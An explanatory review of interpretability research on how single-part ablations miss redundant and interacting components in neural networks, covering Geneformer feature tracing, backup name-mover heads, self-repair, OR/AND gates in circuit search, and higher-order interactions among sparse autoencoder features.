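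He counted an edge when the change met two conditions. Its average had to exceed half its standard deviation across cells, a measure of effect size called Cohen's d, and it had to go in the same direction in more than 70% of the cells. The paper sets the results beside those of the earlier tracing:

| | Labelled features | All active features |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
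| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Edges | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
| Average edges per feature | 1,737 | 343 |

The edges were unevenly distributed. Half the features had 284 or fewer, and eight had none, but 72 had more than 1,000 each. Kendiukhov calls these 72 features hubs. The largest, labeled "negative regulation of gene expression", had 2,138 edges. Eight of the top 20 hubs had no label. From this he concludes that selecting features by label systematically misses some of the most important ones, and that the earlier sample misrepresented the network.

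The headline comparison, a 27-fold increase in edges, is not a fair one. The runs used different numbers of cells and later layers, and the 52,116 edges did not come from 30 features. According to the earlier paper they came from 120, 30 in each of four layers. That paper lists 41,684 edges for layer 5 alone. (Its counts for the four layers add up to 164,872, so its totals don't agree with one another either.)

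The 30 labelled features in layer 5 averaged 116 edges per later layer, compared with 114 for all 4,065 features in the full tracing. The two runs also gave similar counts in the layers where they can be compared directly, with 191 edges per labelled feature and 171 per feature overall in layer 6, and 62 and 63 in layer 17. Scaling the labelled sample from 30 features to 4,065, and from 12 later layers to three, predicts about 1.41 million edges, within 2% of the number Kendiukhov found. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the two runs used different cells, but it makes it unlikely that the labelled sample gave a distorted picture of how connected the layer is.

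The claim about hubs has a similar problem. Eight of the top 20 hubs (40%) had no label, but 46% of all 4,065 features also had none. If labels were unrelated to being a hub, about nine of the top 20 would lack one. Kendiukhov notes that labels are no more common among hubs than elsewhere, which supports a narrower conclusion than "annotation bias". Choosing by label excludes nearly 1,900 features, including those eight hubs, but it isn't especially likely to exclude hubs.

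The sample's small size is a bigger problem than the sampling rule. Thirty features drawn at random from the layer have only a 42% chance of including any of the 72 hubs. A small sample can therefore estimate the average number of edges well but miss the features with the most edges, and finding those was the main benefit of tracing every feature.

It is harder to say how many of the 1.39 million edges are real. With 4,065 features traced and 13,824 features in the three later layers, Kendiukhov screened about 56 million pairs, and he reports no correction for pairs that would pass by chance. The switch from 200 cells to 20 makes this omission more serious. If the changes were pure noise, normally distributed around zero, a pair would exceed the effect-size threshold about 4% of the time with 20 cells and almost never with 200. Four per cent of 56 million is over 2 million pairs, which exceeds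 the number of edges he reported.

That figure overestimates the number of false edges, because the rule about direction would remove some of the 2 million, and a later feature that is inactive with or without the ablation shows no change. The share of chance edges could be small or large. Kendiukhov correctly says that using fewer cells makes small effects harder to detect, but it also lets more weak or accidental effects cross a fixed threshold. Repeating the tracing on another 20 cells would show how many edges recur and whether the same features are hubs.

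Geneformer's dictionaries are also TopK dictionaries, with 32 active features per position. In Li's tests, a feature that crossed the cut-off typically changed in strength by 6 to 10 times as much as the underlying score did, so some of Kendiukhov's edges probably reflect small shifts that the dictionary magnified. An edge count also measures only how many later features respond to a hub, not how much the hub affects the model's predictions.

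Kendiukhov's exhaustive tracing covered one layer and one type of cell. Geneformer's dictionaries have about 83,000 features across all 18 layers, so the 4,065 he traced are about 5% of them. Even in layer 5, he left out 543 features because they were rarely active in K562 cells, though some of these could be common in other tissues. He also ablated the features one at a time, apart from a separate experiment on eight groups of three, so a feature might show few edges or none if another feature could compensate for its removal.

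## Backup mechanisms that single removals do not reveal

Like features, attention heads, neurons and edges can compensate for one another, so a researcher who removes them one at a time may conclude that none of them matters. Whether a single removal misleads depends on how the parts combine, and with two parts there are few enough cases to list them all.

### OR, AND and addition

Suppose two parts, A and B, feed a later part, C, which determines the output. Each of A and B is either on (1), as in the clean run, or off (0), as in the corrupted run. C can combine them in three simple ways:

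| A | B | C with OR | C with AND | C with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation starts with both parts on (top row) and switches one off (a middle row). With OR, C stays at 1, so ablation shows no effect. With AND, C drops from 1 to 0, and with addition it drops from 2 to 1. Denoising starts with both parts off (bottom row) and switches one on (a middle row). C then rises from 0 to 1 with OR or addition, but stays at 0 with AND.

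| Test | OR | AND | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one part | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Ablate both parts | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Restore one part | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Ablating single parts misses OR, restoring single parts misses AND, and both tests detect addition. Comparing the loss from ablating A and B together with the sum of their separate losses also distinguishes the three. With OR, the joint loss is 1 and the sum is 0, so the effect is superadditive. With AND, the joint loss is 1 and the sum is 2, so the effect is subadditive. With addition, the two are equal.

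Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements gates and show that a one-layer, two-head transformer can implement all three. Their construction uses ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves others unchanged. If x is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, C = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate, because it equals 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1 or 2. C = ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate, because it equals 1 only when x is 2.

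Gates in real models are rarely this clean. As an invented example, a model might score 3.0 with both parts, 2.6 without A, 2.8 without B and 0 without either. Separate ablations give losses of 0.4 and 0.2, and a researcher who ignores effects below 0.5 would discard both parts, although the model cannot do the task without at least one of them. (With three interchangeable parts, removing two at a time would not reveal the problem either.)

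### How researchers found backup heads

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small completing the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had identified three attention heads late in the network that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, which they called name movers. To check for other heads doing the same job, they removed all three at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%.

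They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affected the output and called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one mostly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Including the backups in the circuit did not make it complete. Wang and colleagues searched step by step for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the circuit's score after removal differed from the full model's by up to 3.09 points, compared with the full model's normal score of 3.56. These sets mixed heads with different roles, and the researchers could not explain them.

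They guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. The ablation effect is how much that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

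In most layers and on most prompts, the effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the answer, even though ablation also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one, though the replacement was only partial on average.

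*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the measurement to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. The paper defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the model recovers when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

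Some of this repair involves no backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. For example, if the correct word has a logit of 10 and one head supplies 0.5 of it, removing that head leaves 9.5. If the rescaling multiplies this by 1.02, the logit becomes 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

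### Parts that were already pushing back

Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of MLP neurons that oppose what an earlier head writes and stop opposing it when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general. In their account, the later part was already opposing the earlier one and stops when the earlier one is removed, so nothing switches on after the ablation.

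They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. An ablation is one setting of such a neuron, which cannot show whether a later part switches on at some point or responds gradually. The researchers therefore set the core neurons to a range of doses. A dose of +1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite version. At each dose they measured how much each later part contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

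contribution = own + γ × dose

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose one has an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5. At the normal dose of +1 it contributes −1.0, which opposes the answer. It contributes +0.5 at a dose of 0 and +2.0 at a dose of −1. Replacing the core neuron's activity with its average typically brings the dose near 0, so the part goes from opposing the answer to supporting it. A researcher who sees this may mistake the part for a backup that has just switched on, but its contribution is always its own value plus γ times the dose.

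Of the 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. This is evidence against a sudden switch, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

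The evidence is narrower than the claim because the researchers tested only one task, with a one-word answer, and chose the 81 parts because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The rule held only between doses of +1 and −1, beyond which the responses levelled off. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the repair, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two studies used different tasks and interventions.

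Parts of a network often oppose each other in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. Scaling a layer's output up or down in Llama 3.1 8B made the next layer's opposition grow or shrink almost in proportion. When the output was removed entirely, the next layer often supplied some of the missing signal, especially early in the network.

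Patrawala and colleagues caution that this last effect may have a separate cause, because a model never runs with a layer missing in normal use. The pattern is also absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers. But in most of the model families they studied, it makes small removal effects harder to interpret. Removing a part may have little effect because the part is unimportant, because another part does the same job, because a part that counteracted it now does so less, or because rescaling has made up for the loss.

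### What automated searches do with an OR gate

Automated searches for circuits run into the same problem. Chen and colleagues analyse three families of search methods: greedy pruning, gradient estimates and learned masks. When these methods look for edges whose ablation changes the output, they handle OR gates differently.

**Greedy pruning** removes one edge at a time and discards it permanently if the output barely changes. Suppose the search tests the edge from A first. C stays at 1 because B is still on, so the search discards that edge. With A's edge gone, removing the edge from B makes C fall to 0, so the search keeps B's edge. The final circuit reproduces the behaviour but contains only half of the gate, and which half depends on the order in which the edges are tested.

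**Gradient estimates** score each edge by the slope of C with everything else left on. When both parts are on, x = 2, where the OR function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat, so both edges have zero slope and the method discards them. Averaging the slope while removing only A doesn't help, because the function is also flat from x = 2 to x = 1. If A and B fade out together, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. Each edge then gets an average slope of 0.5, and the method detects both.

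**Learned masks** give every edge a weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the weights together to keep the output close to the full model's while using as few edges as possible. Keeping A, B or both reproduces the output equally well, but keeping both uses an extra edge, so training tends to keep only one, and the initial weights determine which.

Searching by denoising reverses these results, so an AND gate is now the difficult case. Chen and colleagues confirmed the pattern by running one method from each family on their small transformer:

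| Method | OR, by ablation | AND, by ablation | OR, by denoising | AND, by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy pruning | one edge | both | both | one edge |
| Gradient estimates | neither | both | both | neither |
| Learned masks | one edge | both | both | one edge |

Most searches use ablation, so they find every edge of each AND gate but keep at most one edge of each OR gate. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that when edges are interchangeable, small differences in the prompts can change which one greedy pruning keeps, so a single task can yield several valid circuits.

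### Combining ablation and denoising

Ablation and denoising tests each find edges that the other misses, so Chen and colleagues ran both and combined the results. Greedy pruning keeps an edge if the sum of its ablation and denoising effects exceeds the cut-off, the gradient method adds its two estimates, and the mask method learns two sets of weights and averages them. This takes roughly twice as much computation as one search. Testing combinations of edges instead would quickly become impractical as the number of edges grew.

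Comparing the two searches also indicates how the edges combine. An edge found only by the ablation search belongs to an AND gate, one found only by the denoising search belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both is additive. This works only if the searches keep similar numbers of edges. If ablation returns 100 edges and denoising returns 60, many additive edges will appear only in the ablation search and be mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both searches the same number of edges, a rule they based on tests with a 100-edge circuit.

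The AND, OR and additive labels were checked on GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges that led into the same part. Removing a second AND edge did little further damage, removing a single OR edge had almost no effect, and removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. These results match the truth tables. In the name task, OR edges usually came from heads with the same role, as backups would, and AND edges from heads with different roles that the later part needs together.

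The main tests used GPT-2 small on three tasks: the Mary and John task, the year-range task that Michael Hanna and colleagues studied, and a test of grammatical agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". Circuits ranged from 100 to 5,000 edges. To measure completeness, the researchers removed each circuit from the model and recorded how much performance fell. It fell more when they removed a circuit found by the combined search than when they removed one of equal size found by the ablation search. The gap was largest for gradient estimates, which find no OR edges by ablation.

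This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit can pass while missing a backup that depends on one of the circuit's parts. Marks and colleagues' check works the same way and has the same limit. Greater damage shows that the combined circuit contains more of what the model needs, but not that it contains every backup.

If ablation searches choose arbitrarily between interchangeable edges, their results should vary between runs, and including both edges should reduce the variation. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random starting points and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits disagreed. Adding denoising reduced the average disagreement for every method, task and size. For the name task, the reductions were:

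| Edges in the circuit | Greedy pruning | Gradient estimates | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The paper gives these reductions but not the disagreement before and after, so it is unclear what share of the variation disappeared. The reductions are smallest for the gradient method because its circuits varied least to begin with. That method consistently misses both edges of an OR gate, whereas the other methods find one of them, more or less at random. Runs can therefore agree on a circuit that is incomplete.

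The combined circuits were hardly more faithful than those from ablation alone, except with gradient estimates, where the combined search was clearly more faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the small difference makes it difficult to demonstrate an advantage over existing methods, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Both results follow from the truth tables. One edge of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the behaviour, so adding the second does not improve faithfulness. The gradient method started with neither edge, so it had more to gain from the combined search. A researcher who wants only to reproduce a behaviour has little reason to run the combined search. It is more useful to someone who wants to disable the behaviour or to know what will happen when part of the circuit fails.

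The tests also don't show how common OR gates are. Greedy pruning found roughly equal numbers of OR, AND and additive edges, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges because they rank edges by individual effect.

### Heads that do little until others fail

The combined search works when both parts of an OR gate are active in the clean run, but some backups are not. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remeasured the name task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the right and wrong names from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution to that margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Denoising inserts a head's output from the clean run, when the name movers were working, so it would capture about a third of the direct contribution the backups can make.

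Gong and colleagues prove that no score measuring parts individually in the intact model can always tell a backup from an irrelevant part. They construct a model in which, as long as the main parts are working, the two have the same activity, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero. The researchers therefore measure each candidate's effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of main parts, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows.

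In the invented example where heads A and B can each produce the answer and the full score is 3.0, removing B from the intact model doesn't change the score. Once A has been removed, removing B lowers the score by 3.0, so B's effect grows by 3.0. This growth is zero for an irrelevant head, which has no effect in either case, and for any head whose effect is the same in both cases, however important that head is.

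In GPT-2 small, the researchers removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads, including the eight known backups. The ranking put a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score based on the intact model reached 67%, where 50% is chance. The researchers then repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage to the model. The ranking's score fell from 94% to 40%, so the method depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does.

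Finding the known backups does not prove that they carry out the repair. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. The top eight therefore included heads other than the known backups that contribute to the repair.

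The results beyond this task are weaker. Across 12 cases covering four kinds of head, the ranking of heads by growth score agreed with the ranking by actual repair more often than chance in 11 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit always improved it more than adding random heads did, but in three of those models it did no better than adding the next most typical heads of the same kind.

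The method takes only a few runs of the model per candidate, but it also requires first knowing which main parts to remove. In the name task, that knowledge came from Wang and colleagues' detailed study. If a mechanism's main and backup parts are both unknown, there is nothing obvious to remove first.

### A search for backups that found none

Not every circuit seems to have a backup like GPT-2's. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between a person and a thing as the next word. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B using gradient estimates averaged over several points between the clean and corrupted activity. For each model, they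 chose the smallest circuit they tested that reached at least 85% faithfulness. These circuits contained between 2% and 13% of their model's connections.

Removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 6% in every model. The researchers compared this with 100 other sets of 20 high-ranked connections, and even the most damaging of those sets left about 75%. Then they looked for backups directly. They removed the whole circuit from each model and ran the search again on what was left. The best new circuit reached less than 0.1% faithfulness in all four models. They repeated the search after removing only the top 20 connections:

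| Model | Faithfulness of the best new circuit | Faithfulness of the whole remaining model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.6% | 1.5% |

This is good evidence that these connections are necessary, and that no small, separate circuit performs the whole task when they are removed. It also shows that backups on the scale of GPT-2's name movers are not universal. Punzo and colleagues add that the test does not rule out redundancy spread across a large set of connections, or a backup that would show up only with a different measure of success or different sentences.

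The second search may also have missed backups. The table shows that its best circuit did about as well as the whole remaining model, but without the top 20 connections that model could barely do the task, so there was almost nothing left to find. This would happen if the 20 included an early step that all later parts depend on, even if some of the later steps had backups. One likely candidate is the connection from the input to the first MLP, which was among the highest-scoring. It appears to prepare information about the verb for later use, so cutting it would also disable any backup that relies on that information.

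The first search may also have included some backups in the original circuits, which contained between 1,342 and 16,806 connections. Averaging gradients can reveal both connections into an OR gate if the inputs change together. If so, removing a whole circuit would remove both the main parts and their backups.

Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's backups by removing only the three heads that write the answer and leaving the earlier steps intact. Punzo and colleagues found that later MLPs contribute most directly to the choice between a person and a thing. A fairer test for backups in the later steps would be to remove those MLPs, keep the first one, and measure which other parts gain influence.

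## Mechanisms of three or more parts that pairwise tests miss

Removing two parts together reveals whether they back each other up, but if three parts are interchangeable, the researcher has to remove all three to see an effect. Likewise, restoring two parts has no effect if a mechanism needs three. Each additional part tested together multiplies the number of combinations to test.

### Interactions of order two and three

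A group of parts interacts when its joint effect differs from what its smaller subgroups predict. Let L(A) be the loss in the model's score when a researcher removes part A, and L(AB) the loss from removing A and B together. The two-way interaction is

I(AB) = L(AB) − L(A) − L(B)

This is 0 when the two effects add up, +1 for an OR gate and −1 for an AND gate. The three-way interaction is

I(ABC) = L(ABC) − L(AB) − L(AC) − L(BC) + L(A) + L(B) + L(C)

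Mathematicians call this pattern inclusion-exclusion. Each part appears in two of the three pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes its separate effect one time too many, and the last three terms add it back.

Suppose removing A lowers a model's score by 1.0 points, and removing B or C lowers it by 0.5 each. Removing any two lowers the score by the sum of their individual drops, which is 1.5 for AB, 1.5 for AC and 1.0 for BC. A researcher who stops at pairs would conclude that the parts work independently and would expect removing all three to lower the score by 2.0. If the actual drop is 3.0, the three-way interaction is that drop minus the sum of the pair drops plus the sum of the single drops, or 3.0 − 4.0 + 2.0 = 1.0.

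The interaction order is the number of parts that must change together before a joint effect appears, which is three in this example. It depends on the starting point. Three interchangeable backups have order three in the intact model, but removing one leaves the other two with order two. This is why Gong and colleagues could find GPT-2's backup heads one at a time after removing the main ones.

### A mechanism that needs any three of five parts

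Suppose a mechanism has five parts and outputs 1 when at least three of them are on and 0 otherwise. In the intact model, removing any one or two parts leaves at least three on, so all 15 of these tests show no change. Restoring any one or two parts when all five are off also changes nothing. The simplest gradient estimates would miss all five parts too, because the output is flat around both the all-on and all-off states. Greedy pruning by ablation, which Chen and colleagues also analysed, would find only three of the parts, because it would drop the other two and never put them back.

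Removing about half the parts at random works better than removing pairs. The researcher tosses a coin for each part to decide whether to keep it. If a mechanism has five parts and needs any three to work, 16 of the 32 possible outcomes for those parts leave too few on. Each random run therefore has an even chance of stopping the mechanism, even though the researcher doesn't know which parts belong together.

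The runs also show how much each part matters on average. When A is on, the mechanism needs two of the other four parts, which happens in 11 of 16 cases. When A is off, it needs three of them, which happens in 5 of 16. The average effect of A is therefore 6/16, or 0.375, and the other parts have the same effect. The best prediction that only adds up single effects is 0.5 + 0.375 × (number of parts on − 2.5):

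| Parts on | Number of settings | True output | Prediction from single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.44 |

The true output has a variance of 0.25 across the 32 settings, and the prediction has an average squared error of 0.074, so single-part terms explain about 70% of the variance.

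Adding terms for pairs does not reduce the error. If exactly one of the other three parts is on, the mechanism needs both A and B, like an AND gate. If two are on, either A or B is enough, like an OR gate. Each case occurs in three of the eight backgrounds, and the two interactions have opposite signs, so they cancel. In the remaining two backgrounds, where none or all of the other parts are on, A and B make no difference. The 30% that single effects leave unexplained comes from three-way interactions (16%) and one five-way interaction (14%).

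Random removal thus identifies all five parts, each of which looked irrelevant when removed alone, and the unexplained 30% indicates that their effects do not simply add up. But a real model contains much more than these five parts. If they are among 1,000 features, removing a random half still stops the mechanism half the time, but it may damage the model so badly that the output means little. Removing a random tenth does less damage, but it removes three or more of the five only 0.9% of the time.

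Small networks trained on modular addition are a real but less clear-cut example. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number such as 31, so 20 + 15 gives 4. The networks represent the numbers as waves of several frequencies. Each frequency gives the right answer the highest score but also gives some wrong answers high scores. The right answer stands out clearly only when the scores from all the frequencies are added. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes this as majority voting by neurons, each of which gives a biased signal about the answer.

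*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measures accuracy after filtering out random subsets of the 15 frequencies in such a network's input weights. Removing two left 94% accuracy, removing eight left 44%, and keeping only two gave 10%, compared with 3% for guessing. Extra frequencies helped most in the middle of the range, where keeping eight instead of six raised accuracy from 40% to 58%. A researcher who removed random pairs from the intact network would see a loss of about 6 points and could underestimate how much the network depends on these frequencies together. Accuracy falls gradually, partly because the figures average over many inputs and random choices. The frequencies are also not interchangeable, since removing the two strongest left only 83%.

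### Three-way removals in Geneformer

In the paper where he traced every active feature in layer 5 of Geneformer, Kendiukhov also tested triplets of features. He chose eight triplets, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven of them the three features shared a biological pathway (vesicle transport, mitosis or metabolism), and the eighth combined the DNA damage response with mitosis. He removed the features singly, in pairs and all together, in 200 K562 cells each time, and measured how the features in layer 17 changed.

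Kendiukhov divided the size of each joint effect by the sum of the separate effects, so a ratio of 1 means the effects add up and a lower ratio means the joint effect is subadditive. The ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for same-pathway triplets. Each of the 5,000 cases combined a triplet with a layer 17 feature that responded to it, and 4,703 were subadditive, 290 additive and seven superadditive. Kendiukhov interprets this as "deep redundancy without synergy", arguing that redundancy deepens with each order and that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once.

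If redundancy means that the features can replace one another, the ratios are evidence against it. When features back each other up, as in an OR gate, their joint effect is larger than the sum of their individual effects, and only seven of the 5,000 cases show this.

Parts in series produce ratios below 1. Suppose the layer 0 feature drives the layer 5 feature, which drives the layer 11 feature, and the signal has no other route. Removing any one, any two or all three of them stops the signal, for a loss of 1, so the ratio is 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets. A gate that needs all three inputs gives the same figures, so Kendiukhov's results cannot rule out such gates. The three-way interaction doesn't settle the matter either, because it is +1 both for the chain (1 − 3 + 3) and for three interchangeable backups (1 − 0 + 0).

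If some of the signal has another route, the ratios lie between those of a chain and those of simple addition. Suppose each removal halves whatever signal is left. Removing one feature then reduces the signal by 0.5, removing two by 0.75 and removing three by 0.875. The ratio is 0.75 for pairs and 0.58 for triplets, almost exactly Kendiukhov's figures. The fall from pairs to triplets therefore need not mean that redundancy deepens, because the same overlap at every step also lowers the ratio with each feature removed.

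His use of Cohen's d could also lower the ratios, because it divides the average change by its standard deviation across cells. Suppose two removals have effects that add up but vary independently from cell to cell. Removing both doubles the average change but multiplies the standard deviation by only √2, so d grows by a factor of √2 instead of 2. The ratio is then 0.71, and for three removals it is 0.58.

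| Arrangement | Ratio for pairs | Ratio for triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that add up | 1 | 1 |
| Effects that add up but vary independently across cells, measured by Cohen's d | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Each removal halves the remaining signal | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Chain with no other route | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Geneformer, same pathway | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The second row applies only if the divisor in Cohen's d is the standard deviation of the change itself. If Kendiukhov instead divided by the ordinary spread of the feature's activity, d would not create this effect. Reporting the average changes as well as d would show how much of the subadditivity is real.

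Other evidence favours a chain with side routes over overlap alone. In his earlier tracing study, Kendiukhov found that features for the same process drive one another across layers. Removing a layer 0 feature for the DNA damage response strongly reduced a layer 5 feature for the same response (d = −3.84). Removing the layer 5 feature reduced a layer 17 feature for cell division (−2.66), and so did removing the layer 0 feature (−2.30). He interprets this last effect as a "skip connection" that bypasses layer 5, although it may also have passed through layer 5.

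The triplet that crosses two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, about as low as the others. Its pathways, DNA damage response and mitosis, are the ones that the earlier study found linked in a chain. The experiment included no triplet of unrelated features, so it cannot show whether low ratios are specific to connected features or would occur with any three features.

A more direct test would be to remove the layer 0 feature while holding the layer 5 feature at its normal strength. If the effect on layer 17 mostly disappears, the layer 0 feature acts mainly through the layer 5 feature. If it mostly remains, the two act by separate routes that overlap later. Kendiukhov notes that eight triplets are few. A single layer with 4,065 active features has about 11 billion, so we can't infer much about other kinds of triplet from the near absence of superadditive effects in his eight.

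### How much single and pairwise effects explain

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) ran a broader test in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. Instead of choosing triplets, they removed random halves of a small set of features and measured how much of the result low-order terms could explain.

For each prompt, the experiment used the 16 features with the largest strengths at one layer and one token position. Each trial kept some of these features, removed the rest, and left everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error. Of the 65,536 possible subsets, the experiment sampled 384, using 256 to fit a prediction and the other 128 to test it. The first-order model has 17 coefficients, one for each feature plus a constant. The pairwise model adds 120, one for each pair.

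The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of variance left unexplained. SAR₁ is what remains after single effects, and SAR₂ is what remains after pairs. In the three-of-five example, both are 0.30. Ma and colleagues prove that when each feature is kept independently with the same probability, SAR at any order equals the share of variance due to interactions above that order.

The tests covered three models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and six behaviours, including the Mary and John task, subject–verb agreement and recall of facts. Across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single effects explained about 92% or more of the variance on a typical prompt. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores over the 128 test subsets, rose on average from 0.978 with single effects to 0.996 with pairs, and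 it improved in all 18 combinations.

To check that the improvement didn't come just from the extra coefficients, the researchers replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms. The pairwise model did better in every setting. This shows that pairs matter more than typical triplets, though a few of the 560 possible triplets could still be important.

SAE features were also better units for this kind of analysis than arbitrary directions. When Ma and colleagues re-expressed the same 16 contributions in randomly rotated directions that spanned the same space and had the same total, the median SAR₁ rose in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, it rose from 0.022 to 0.120.

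These results are encouraging for researchers who study features one at a time, but an additive model with high rank fidelity can still be wrong about what a particular removal will do. In the three-of-five example, the additive prediction from single effects ranks every working setting above every failing one, so a researcher could use it to choose combinations that work. It also predicts that removing two parts from the intact mechanism lowers the output from 1.44 to 0.69, although the true output does not change.

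Pairwise effects mattered more when adding features than when removing them. The steering experiment used 16 published features for Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer from 12 to 30, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Rank fidelity rose from 0.587 with single effects to 0.779 with pairs, while the unexplained share of variance fell from 64% to 39%. Testing each steering feature separately would have given only a rough idea of how a combination would perform.

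The remaining 39% is not necessarily evidence of organised mechanisms with three or more parts, because the score was the number of correct answers, and borderline questions can flip in ways that no low-order model will predict. In economics, engineering, law and mathematics, the pairwise model ranked combinations slightly or clearly worse than the first-order model did, probably because it had more coefficients to fit and only 100 questions per subject.

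The main comparison in the removal experiments used fairly late layers, where features have little remaining computation in which to interact. On a task that asks which of two numbers is greater, single effects left 32% of the variance unexplained in Llama's layer 8, and adding pairwise effects reduced this to 10%. At layer 21, the figures were 6% and 1.5%. In layer 4 of GPT-2 small, single and pairwise effects together left roughly 20% of the variance unexplained on a copying task. The variance left unexplained by single effects usually fell with depth, but for copying in Llama it was higher in layer 27 than in layer 8.

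Each test also covers only one layer and one token position, so it cannot detect backups for the 16 features in other layers or at other positions. Features outside the strongest 16 stay on throughout. When Ma and colleagues varied the number of features in Gemma 3 1B from 6 to 20, the median SAR₁ on number comparison rose from 0.046 to 0.087. Larger sets seem to contain more interactions, but nobody can tell from sets of 20 what happens with thousands of features.

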